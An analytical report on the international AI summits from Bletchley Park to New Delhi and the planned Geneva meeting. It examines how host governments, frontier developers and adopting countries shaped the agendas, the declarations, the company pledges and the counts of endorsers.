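# Who shapes AI governance at international summits: frontier developers, deployers and states

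## The AI summits and the parties that meet there

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Switzerland plans to host the next in Geneva in June 2027. The summits are not based on a treaty. A government volunteers to host each one and picks its theme, and the governments that accept the closing text sign it at the end.

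In 2023 participants at the summits talked mostly about what the most capable AI models might do wrong and what the few firms building them should do about it. By 2026 they talked mostly about how schools, clinics and farmers could get and use AI. Some observers think this shows influence moving from the firms that build the models to the countries that use them. Whether they are right depends partly on who counts as a party and partly on what "influence" means.

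### Developers, deployers and adopting countries

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Governments adopted the word "frontier" at the first summit, where *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) applied it to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", and to some narrower systems that could cause harm. The threshold rises as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier in November 2023 is now far behind it, and a company that stops keeping up is no longer a frontier developer.

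In practice people use the term more loosely than that. Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at Seoul. The copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policy documents, lists IBM and Samsung Electronics as signatories alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. IBM and Samsung build AI models, but few people would put them at the front of the field.

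A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital, bank or ministry, that uses an AI system somebody else built. An adopting country is a country of any size that mainly uses AI from abroad, so the term covers both India and Fiji. India is already the second-largest market of the American developer Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

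Writers on the summits use "deployer" for both organisations and whole countries, often without saying which. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the British chair at Bletchley, "deployers and users" share responsibility for using AI safely. Developers devise safety tests and governments set the overall framework, so "deployer" there does not mean a government acting as regulator. In the New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), countries themselves "develop, adopt and deploy AI". Commentary is even less specific. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, describes a gap between "those who shape AI systems and those expected to adopt them", and the second group could include a village clinic or a national government.

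A hospital can change supplier or let a contract lapse, but it can't pass a law or endorse a declaration as a government can. Governments, however, usually don't choose the software that private banks on their territory buy. A claim that "deployers" have gained influence could therefore be true of governments and false of hospitals, so it is safer to use "deployer" only for the organisation and "adopting country" for the country.

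When a developer releases its own model, people in the field also say that it "deploys" the model, which confuses newcomers. The Bletchley chair's statement uses the word in this sense when it refers to testing models "before and after they are deployed".

States overlap with all of these groups. The United States and China are home to most frontier developers and, according to Nolan, together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Middle powers are other states with real economic or diplomatic weight, and several have their own model builders. France has Mistral AI, which took part in a session with heads of government at Bletchley, and India has Sarvam AI, which signed the company pledge in New Delhi. An adopting country can therefore contain firms that want to sell AI and hospitals that want to buy it cheaply, and its government represents both.

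### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which put a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the companies developing frontier systems. On the second day, leaders of ten of those countries and the EU met executives from AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China was not in this smaller group, which recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models.

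At the meeting, the UK launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and the United States announced its own. The participants also commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to the UK government's account to Parliament. That work has continued as the International AI Safety Report.

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it a "mini summit" in *The AI Seoul Summit*. Leaders met online on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. The organisers added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. The most concrete government outcome was probably a statement of intent to link the new safety institutes in a network. Japan, South Korea and Canada had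 by then said they would set up institutes too. The best-known outcome was the sixteen companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. French officials had told CSIS months earlier that safety would be only one of five topics. The closing statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) deals at length with jobs, energy use and unequal access to AI. Governments launched a platform and incubator for "public interest" AI and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. The United States and the UK did not sign the statement. Shortly afterwards the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

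India was the first host from the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its AI Impact Summit, held in February 2026, was far larger than earlier summits. Singh and colleagues count about 600,000 visitors, delegations from more than 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government. The Indian government organised the work around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups, on subjects such as skills, science and access to AI resources. More than 100 countries took part through those groups, according to the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press service.

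This time the United States and the UK endorsed the declaration, and so did China and Russia. Thirteen companies separately pledged to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve their testing in underrepresented languages. The week also produced announcements of more than $200 billion in investment, and some policymakers told Nolan that the summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

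| Date | Host | Official name | Endorsers of the closing texts | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Bletchley Declaration; first safety institutes; international scientific report |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom (Seoul and online) | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | Plan for a network of safety institutes; Frontier AI Safety Commitments (16 companies at first) |
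| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | AI Action Summit | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, on the day | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; public interest AI platform; energy observatory |
| 16–21 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | India AI Impact Summit | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development | New Delhi Declaration; Frontier AI Impact Commitments (13 companies) |
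| June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland (Geneva) | AI Summit, Geneva | – | – |

Other accounts give different totals, partly because governments can sign after a summit ends. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that New Delhi had 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later, once Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. Climate Action, a sustainability events organiser, gives 61 countries for Paris, where the list from the day has 58. People also mix up countries and organisations. Singh and colleagues at one point credit New Delhi with 92 countries plus the EU and the agricultural fund, but the official list reaches 92 only by including those two.

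The totals are also a poor measure of growing agreement. The small number for the Seoul leaders' declaration reflects who took part in the leaders' session, since 27 countries signed the ministers' statement a day later. A text with few demands is also easier to sign.

### Declarations and company pledges

A summit declaration is a text that governments endorse at the end of a summit without taking on any legal duty. No parliament ratifies it and no court can order a government to follow it, but a government that ignores it risks some embarrassment. Scholars of international relations call such commitments "soft law". The lack of legal duty makes joining easy, so New Zealand could sign up to the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late. The New Delhi text uses the phrase "voluntary and non-binding" several times.

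Company pledges are separate from the leaders' declarations and have different signatories. A voluntary commitment is a public pledge by companies that no law or court enforces. Governments may broker and announce one, as the UK government did for the sixteen companies at Seoul, but that does not make them parties to it. In the Australian Department of Industry's edition of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments but do not adopt them or take on any duty to check them.

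The Chinese developer Zhipu.ai signed the company pledge at Seoul, but the Chinese government signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement. More organisations had signed the pledge by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Accounts of the summits often conflate the documents, which can make an agreement look broader or firmer than it was. Singh and colleagues, for example, write that at Bletchley countries and companies agreed to state-led testing of new models before release. The passage about testing with companies comes from the chair's statement, which covers ten countries, the EU and the firms present. China and seventeen other countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but had no part in that statement. The statement's wording is also weaker than Singh and colleagues' summary.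 Participants recognised the importance of collaborating on tests, and governments recognised their "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations take place.

Paris is a partial exception to the separation. *AI Action Summit* (2025), from the online digital policy observatory Digital Watch, includes a copy of the statement that lists non-government endorsers after the countries. They include UN bodies, the European consumer organisation BEUC and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The Prime Minister of Canada published a list with only countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

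### Four things that "influence" can mean

Commentators differ on whether influence has moved from frontier developers to deployers and states, or only the agenda has changed. Singh and colleagues lean towards thinking that influence has moved. In their view, India showed that the global conversation "need not be defined exclusively by frontier model developers", and they expect the new direction to be hard to reverse. *Taking stock*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group that took part in the summit, also credits India with a leading role in shaping the agenda, but adds that a voluntary text shows the limits of the ambition behind it. Nolan is more doubtful, pointing out that the declaration calls for equitable AI but sidesteps the concentration of computing power, data and know-how in a few economies and corporations.

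Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states remain the "decisive decision-makers" in setting agendas, negotiating texts and carrying out soft-law commitments, however many companies attend. If he is right, states did not regain influence from developers at New Delhi, because they had never lost it. His evidence stops in mid-2025, before New Delhi, and the meetings he observed in person were mainly UN events and conferences on military AI. His claim is also about international commitments, and states could dominate those negotiations without having any say over what companies train.

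These writers disagree less than they seem to, because they have different things in mind. "Influence" at a summit can mean at least four.

The first is setting the agenda, or deciding what the meeting is about. The agenda has clearly changed, as the official names show by moving from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". Each summit's host clearly gained from this, but it is less clear who else did. India's success in 2026 is little evidence of how much say Fiji or Guatemala had.

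Participants can discuss a subject all week at a summit without influencing the closing documents. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Nolan that people in New Delhi talked urgently in the corridors about risks from child safety to loss of control over AI systems, but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. Influence over a text means getting a clause in, keeping one out or weakening one. Refusing to sign, as the United States and the UK did in Paris, is weaker evidence of influence, because a government may refuse when it has failed to get the wording it wanted.

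Influence can also mean changing a developer's conduct, so that a company does something it would not otherwise have done, such as publishing its safety policy or testing a model in a language it had neglected. The main difficulty is showing that the company would not have done it anyway. The British government says it worked with leading developers before Bletchley and encouraged them to publish their safety policies. Some may have intended to publish anyway, and a signature on a pledge doesn't show whether a company had already planned to act.

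The last and most demanding meaning is deciding whether a model is built or released. At Seoul, the sixteen companies promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. That is a serious promise, but each company judges for itself whether it has reduced the risks enough. None of the four summits' declarations gave any government the right to stop a release, though a state may well have that power under its own laws.

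A party can have one kind of influence and very little of the others. India set the agenda in 2026 and won endorsements from every major power, but neither gave it a say in whether an American or Chinese laboratory releases its next model. A frontier developer could ignore the drafting and still make that decision. The later sections examine each of the four meanings of influence separately, starting with the agenda and the host governments.

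## What the host country decides: agenda, invitations and format

The summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host government decides who may attend and what they discuss. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, writes that the host's "commitment, resources, and priorities" determine a summit's successes and failures. That is about right for the agenda but less convincing for what governments and companies do afterwards.

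### Choosing the host

Even the choice of host is informal. UVEK, the Swiss federal department responsible for communications, wrote the internal papers in *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) for the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet. Its officials knew of no formal process for naming hosts, only a kind of "troika" in which the previous, current and next hosts deal with one another.

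Albert Rösti, the minister who heads UVEK, mentioned Switzerland's interest in hosting an AI summit while at Bletchley Park and again in Paris, where he argued that hosting would help to position the country's universities and companies, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. The Federal Council backed the idea in June 2025, but months later UVEK was still waiting for India's official consent. The government confirmed its bid in January 2026 and expected the final decision at the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). President Guy Parmelin announced there that Geneva would host the 2027 summit, and said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

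India therefore had a large say over which country would host next, while most of the other governments at the New Delhi summit had no formal part in the choice.

### What a host settles before the guests arrive

A host first decides why it is holding the summit and what to call it. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted to draw attention to the pace and risks of AI development, so the first meeting was a "Safety" summit. India called its meeting an "Impact" summit. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, said in September 2025 that AI was "probably the last opportunity" for countries of the Global South to become rich before their populations age.

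The host also decides how senior the guests should be. UVEK estimated that inviting heads of state and government would add several million Swiss francs in security and protocol costs, so it recommended a meeting of ministers. It accepted that such a meeting would probably attract less attention, as the Seoul summit had.

The host divides the summit's subject into themes. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers in New Delhi, described three goals to Transformer, an online publication on AI policy, for its article *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. He wanted countries to discuss how AI could empower people and promote innovation, to present India as "the service provider for AI for the whole world", and to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms. As host, India could put its own export strategy of selling AI services abroad on the same programme as access to computing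 power, which many poorer countries want for themselves.

India set up its seven working groups, called "chakras", under these goals. A subject without a working group can still come up in a panel, but no group of officials will have prepared a proposal on it. One surprising omission was India's own AI safety institute, which Ray noticed was missing from the agenda a few months before the summit.

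The host then decides the invitations and timetable, and can include a country in some sessions but not others. The second-day meeting at Bletchley Park, for example, did not include China. The host also usually writes the first draft of the declaration, so other governments have to argue for changes to a text whose structure they did not choose.

### What gained and lost space between Bletchley Park and New Delhi

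*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, puts attendance at 100 for Bletchley Park, over 1,000 for Paris and 600,000 for New Delhi. Ray gives more than 150 for Bletchley Park. These figures don't measure the same thing. Both Bletchley Park figures cover a small group of invited officials, executives and academics. New Delhi was the first summit that people could attend without an invitation, so its figure includes many who had no contact with negotiators.

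The risks of frontier models were only one topic of the week in New Delhi, which also covered skills, science, economic development, energy use and much else. The Safe and Trusted AI working group, co-chaired by Brazil and Japan, planned to produce a shared collection of tools for testing models and reducing bias, and a "global governance framework for AI" about which Transformer could find few details. Singh said the safety of frontier models was still under discussion, and that in the years since Bletchley Park "the worst has not come true". Transformer countered that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned only a week earlier that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

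*Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), an account by a participant from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, disputes that safety was dropped from the programme. It argues that critics were looking for the wrong thing, because people in New Delhi discussed harms for which evidence already exists, such as bias, online abuse, lost jobs and systems that work badly in local languages. Both accounts are probably right, because they use "safety" for different things. The New Delhi summit gave more time to present harms and less to the dangers that the Bletchley Park summit was set up to discuss.

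The treatment of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, changed more than that of any other subject. According to Mozilla, participants at Bletchley Park treated it mainly as a security risk, while those in New Delhi treated it as vital to spreading the benefits of AI. Mozilla makes open-source software and has long campaigned for it, so it isn't neutral. But the change it describes fits an agenda built around access, because a country that can't build its own frontier model has an obvious interest in free ones.

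Other subjects received little attention under every host. Alanoca and Okolo argue that solidarity and the effects of AI on society were never central to any of the summits. Mozilla's participant found broad agreement in New Delhi that a few companies should not control AI, but little willingness to discuss how competition law might help prevent that.

### How Paris prepared the change

This shift, and the trade-fair atmosphere that policymakers noticed in New Delhi, had precedents at the Paris summit. According to UVEK, that summit focused on the benefits of AI for medicine, farming and the climate, while also presenting France as a technology hub. Governments there tried to outbid one another with investment pledges in the hundreds of billions.

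France also gave India a prominent role at the Paris summit. As co-chair, Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the meeting with President Emmanuel Macron and announced a follow-up in India. According to UVEK, few other representatives of the Global South attended, and industrialised states dominated the summit, as they had at Bletchley Park and Seoul.

The hosts' influence on this change is hard to separate from that of politics elsewhere. Alanoca and Okolo connect the mood in Paris with the first months of Donald Trump's second presidency and its hostility to regulation. But months before the summit, French officials were already describing safety as one of five topics, so the new US administration can't fully explain the change. Alanoca and Okolo also see New Delhi as largely a continuation of Paris, with the same move away from governance and towards innovation and national AI champions.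 On that view, India mainly added an emphasis on access and on middle powers as a third force beside the United States and China.

### Open doors and reserved rooms

Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the decision to open the New Delhi summit to people without invitations but listed ways it still kept people out. The summit week coincided with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan, which made travel hard for many people. On the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended, civil society organisations had no place in the main discussions.

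Nelson made these points on what Alanoca and Okolo say was the summit's only all-women panel. The organisers scheduled it as the last session of the last day, in a distant room. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, also addressed the panel's theme, warning that companies were gaining control of the vocabulary of AI policy, including words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation". Alanoca and Okolo argue that without critics in the main sessions, nobody there challenges how companies use these words. Sam Altman of OpenAI played down AI's energy use by pointing out that training a human also takes a lot of energy. Alanoca and Okolo thought the comparison misleading and wanted someone present who would object.

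The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, mapped the summit's agenda, and Amber Sinha discussed the results in Tech Policy Press. Drawing on Sinha's article, Alanoca and Okolo conclude that the organisers' commitment to "democratization" left little room for the questions it raises, such as how to redistribute power and value and who should answer for harm. An agenda is imperfect evidence, since speakers can raise accountability in a session whose title doesn't mention it. Still, Mozilla's participant, who was much more positive about the week, also wrote that many of the top sessions were "reserved for the few".

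Some of the people given only a marginal role in the summits have organised their own meetings. The Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS) and AI Safety Connect, for example, are now held regularly around the summits. They give researchers and campaigners somewhere to talk, though probably not much access to the officials who write the declaration.

### Why the crowded summit may still have been a gain

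New Delhi looks better when compared with the earlier summits than with the open summit its critics had in mind. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and some other developing countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but they were guests at a meeting about a problem that others had defined. The working groups in New Delhi involved far more countries, and Brazil co-chaired one of them.

Even some people whose main concern is advanced AI thought this was overdue. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a group that works on AI governance, told Transformer that the AI safety field had done a poor job of including the Global South. Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, said similarly that the field had not done enough to include the region's expertise and circumstances. She and partners in several countries planned to launch a Global South research network on AI safety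 at the summit. If the network lasts, governments that now rely on British or American assessments of a model will have some expertise closer to home.

A broad agenda makes a summit less focused. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, worried that seven working groups would dilute the work begun at Bletchley Park, and would have preferred the hosts to push one or two things. Others want a separate forum for the countries and companies that lead in AI. But a narrower meeting would have had less time for what most developing countries care about, above all access to the technology. Joining the discussion gave them a chance to ask the countries and companies with the chips and models for access, but no means of insisting on it.

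### What Switzerland plans for June 2027

The next summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from the Swiss communications office, BAKOM. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government set two priorities in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026): AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. It also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its summit delegate. She coordinates the preparations, while the federal department UVEK leads the administrative work with the foreign and economic affairs departments.

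Swiss minister Albert Rösti has described the purpose of the Geneva summit differently to different audiences. At a United Nations meeting in July 2026, he stressed that everyone, including developing countries, should have a part in AI (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). In September he told a Swiss technology forum that the most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects (Netzwoche, *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*, 2026).

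UVEK's internal papers record another motive, which ministers mention less often. Officials feared that Geneva was becoming less important as a centre of diplomacy. They thought UN headquarters wanted to move parts of its digital policy to New York, and that Gulf states and others were trying to attract international organisations to their own cities. A summit would help Geneva defend its position. This explains why a small country would volunteer to host, though it doesn't make the Swiss offer to mediate between the great powers insincere.

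The Swiss budget is small. UVEK first estimated that a summit of ministers would cost about 5 million Swiss francs, compared with roughly 43 million for the British summit and 13 million euros for the French one, without security. UVEK offered 2 million and the foreign department about 1.4 million in staff and services, which left a gap of roughly 2 million. In June 2025 officials wrote that Switzerland could not host the summit unless they closed this gap. They later reported promises of 2.5 million from cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil society groups, some still only verbal. By August 2026 the estimate for the main event had risen to about 6 million.

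Outside money helped decide whether the summit would happen. The government insists that sponsors will not influence the direction, the agenda or the political outcomes, and nothing published so far suggests that they have. Comparing the final programme with the list of sponsors would be a useful check, since companies that sell or build AI were among those interested. IBM, which signed the Seoul pledge, told UVEK early on that it might take part or give support.

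Switzerland is also saving money by holding the summit alongside other events. These are PAIRS and the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. Alanoca and Okolo have doubts about AI for Good because almost half the speakers at its previous edition came from technology companies. They want civil society groups to help design the Geneva agenda, and support for people who can't easily get a visa or pay for a hotel in such an expensive city. Another official partner, the association digitalswitzerland, is planning a large side event and a Swiss AI action plan, as it announced in *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*.

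Consultation began early but on a small scale. On 1 April 2026, the group ICT4Peace held a workshop in Zurich at the government's invitation, where about 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society discussed possible objectives, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Attendance was by invitation, but the organisers also accepted written contributions through an open call. They sent the government a report on the workshop and the contributions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026).

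Since then a series of approved events called "Road to Geneva" has widened the discussion. A conference near Lausanne on 10 November, which C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) announced, took up middle powers' dependence on American and Chinese AI. India, the previous host, remains closely involved, and Parmelin called it a key partner in October, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). The most recent event was an Indian-Swiss roundtable in Bengaluru on data governance, energy use in data centres and access to computing, which Free Press Journal reported on 2 December in *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties, Trustworthy Technology Takes Centre Stage* (2026). Some of New Delhi's agenda is evidently carrying over to Geneva.

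Swiss members of parliament, by contrast, want the summit to address the concerns of Bletchley Park. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues asked the government to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement on severe AI risks. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government opposed their motion in November, though it shared part of the concern. Members from all the parliamentary groups back a separate motion to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, according to Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026). Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who supports this motion, writes in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that the government now recommends accepting it. He wants international ground rules for extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and large banks, and independent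 testing of models that today are mostly checked by their makers.

Domestic politics can also change a host's agenda. The host's own legislators and voters have an influence over it that foreign governments and companies can't easily match.

### How far a host's power reaches

A host controls the agenda for only one summit. France gave frontier risk less prominence fifteen months after Britain had made it the subject of its own summit, and the United Arab Emirates can change the emphasis again in 2028. The initiatives that outlast a summit, such as the British safety institute and the international scientific report, usually have their own staff and budget.

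Hosts find it harder still to change what companies do. Before the New Delhi summit, Singh told Transformer that he wanted frontier developers to share data on how people use their models, so that governments could plan training for workers. The companies promised usage data in their New Delhi pledge, which is probably the best example of an Indian priority influencing them. But it was a modest request, because Anthropic was already publishing such figures and each company could still decide how much to reveal.

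## How declarations are negotiated and what their wording shows

Officials usually finish a summit declaration before leaders arrive, working from the host's draft in the preceding weeks. Each government decides whether to sign the whole text, and there is no vote. A host that needs a particular government's signature therefore has to find out what that government would refuse to sign and remove it.

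### From the host's draft to a list of names

The European Union documents this process more fully than most governments do. Its executive, the European Commission, asks the 27 member governments for approval before it endorses even a non-binding text. The Council of the European Union, where those governments meet, lists the steps for the Paris statement in a note, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The Commission announced on 19 November 2024 that it intended to endorse the summit's outcome, and on 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate. The Commission presented drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, revised the text in response to their discussions and written comments, and submitted a final version on 4 February.

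The member governments approved that version by correspondence. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), the vote closed on the evening of 6 February, after two extensions, with every delegation in favour. Italy endorsed the text without committing to join its "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", and added a statement that it would decide later because too few details were available.

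Even then, the wording was not final. In the version that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), governments report that they "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". France published the statement four days later without that sentence, and the governments no longer reported joint work but only took note of other people's efforts and discussions. The timing would fit a last attempt to win over a hesitant government, but the drafts don't record who asked for the change.

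### The New Delhi draft beside the final text

The timetable for New Delhi was tighter. On 15 January 2026 the Council secretariat circulated the Commission's plan to join discussions on a declaration, and national officials had it on their agenda a week later, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), an entry in its register of EU documents. By 10 February the officials had a text marked "revised", listed in the Council's register as the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026).

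A clause-by-clause comparison of that draft with the final text from India's Ministry of External Affairs shows almost no differences. The preamble, the seven thematic passages and the conclusion appear in the same order, and no clause became stronger or weaker. The final text corrects "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "we will work to fostering" to "we will work to foster", uses the British spelling of "centered", and adds a comma. It also removes a blank for the number of countries and replaces the placeholder endorsers "A", "B" and "C" with real names. The copy that went to EU governments for endorsement three days later, the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), has the same wording as the draft, including the spelling mistakes.

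Officials had therefore settled the substance at least nine days before 19 February, when the participants "gathered in New Delhi" according to the preamble. The Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) records that EU ambassadors had the endorsement on their agenda for 18 February. Anyone who came to the summit hoping to add a clause was too late, however persuasive the corridor conversations that Mark Brakel described to Nolan were.

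The Indian government still did not publish the declaration straight away. TIME reported that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said the final draft would appear on Saturday 21 February with a full list of signatories. The wording hadn't changed for more than a week, so he was presumably waiting for signatures.

### What had gone before 10 February

Any bargaining between governments over substance took place before the revised draft and left only indirect traces, some of them in names. According to Singh and colleagues, the Safe and Trusted AI working group proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for its shared testing tools. In the declaration, the corresponding passage has the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", and the commons is called the "Trusted AI Commons". The United States and the UK, which had both dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes in 2025, may have influenced the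 change. But Singh and colleagues write that India, the host, did not push to include safety in the declaration, so it may have given the word up easily or never wanted it.

The Paris statement refers to human rights, gender equality, consumer protection and avoiding market concentration, and it recommits governments to a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. The New Delhi text includes none of these. It also omits the word "governance", which governments used six times at Seoul and five times in Paris.

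This doesn't prove that anyone demanded the cuts. India had seen two important governments refuse to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, and a drafter who expects a refusal can leave the phrase likely to cause it out of the first version, so that no later draft shows a deletion. If that is what happened, the American refusal in Paris may have shaped the New Delhi text more than any comments Washington sent on the draft. This kind of influence is hard to prove and can't be found by looking only at tracked changes.

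### Why Washington and London declined one text and endorsed the next

The two governments that declined to sign the Paris statement, Britain and the United States, had different complaints. The British prime minister's office could not agree to all parts of it, according to UK media reports cited by the Indian news site The Wire. Singh and colleagues quote a fuller explanation, that the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. Vice President JD Vance set out the American position in a speech at the summit. He wanted governments to talk about AI's opportunities, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" and warned against cooperating with China.

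The British complaint was at least partly that the statement contained too little, while the American one was that its approach went too far. A host could address the American complaint by deleting text, but not the British one. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, doesn't separate the two complaints. In her account, both governments thought the statement would slow innovation and did too little on security.

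The American endorsement in New Delhi surprised some observers because the administration still opposed global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people, and he preferred rules for specific uses and sectors (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Brookings called the endorsement noteworthy for an administration that has withdrawn from several multilateral organisations, and noted that Kratsios called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity". He accepted that there should be some domestic rules while objecting to international ones.

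The US endorsement is less surprising given the text, which contains no governance to reject. The text promises respect for national sovereignty and national laws, recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and calls for policy frameworks that "enable innovation". The United States could sign it on the same day as Kratsios's speech without contradicting him.

The EU endorsed the same declaration but described it quite differently from Washington. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) lists "strengthening global AI governance" among the purposes of the endorsement. The declaration's wording is closer to Washington's reading. Its closest match to the Commission's reading is a call for more international cooperation and a promise to foster "shared understanding".

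Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is harder to explain. It declined to sign in Paris in 2025, citing gaps on global governance and national security, but the New Delhi text has less on global governance, and its only passage on security is about AI systems rather than states. If those gaps had been the real obstacles, Britain should have declined again. Its priorities may have changed over the year, or its stated reasons may have been incomplete and it did not want to take a different position from the United States either time. The second explanation is a guess, but it fits both decisions.

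### How many endorsed the New Delhi Declaration

The different totals reported for New Delhi are all consistent. Vaishnaw said the 88 endorsers of 21 February comprised 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming projects.

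Governments then joined in ones and twos. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has an earlier list of 89 names, which includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. IANS reported all three as late additions on 24 February, when the total reached 91. The ministry's fullest list has 92, and by elimination the additional country is Colombia.

| Stage | Total | Countries | Organisations | Newly added |
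|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of 21 February | 88 | 86 | 2 | – |
| List from the embassy in Belgrade | 89 | 87 | 2 | Bangladesh |
| Announcement of 24 February | 91 | 89 | 2 | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
| The ministry's fullest list | 92 | 90 | 2 | Colombia |

The correct count is 90 countries and two organisations. CEPA writes "some 91 countries", but that figure combines countries and organisations. Brookings correctly says that the United States "joined 91 countries and international organizations", which makes 92 with the United States included.

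Small slips of this kind are common in writing on the summits. Singh and colleagues give 57 states for the Paris statement in their text and 58 in their table. For the Seoul Declaration, they give a total of nine countries but list ten, plus the EU. These slips don't change an argument much, but anyone comparing summits should count the names on the official list and note its date.

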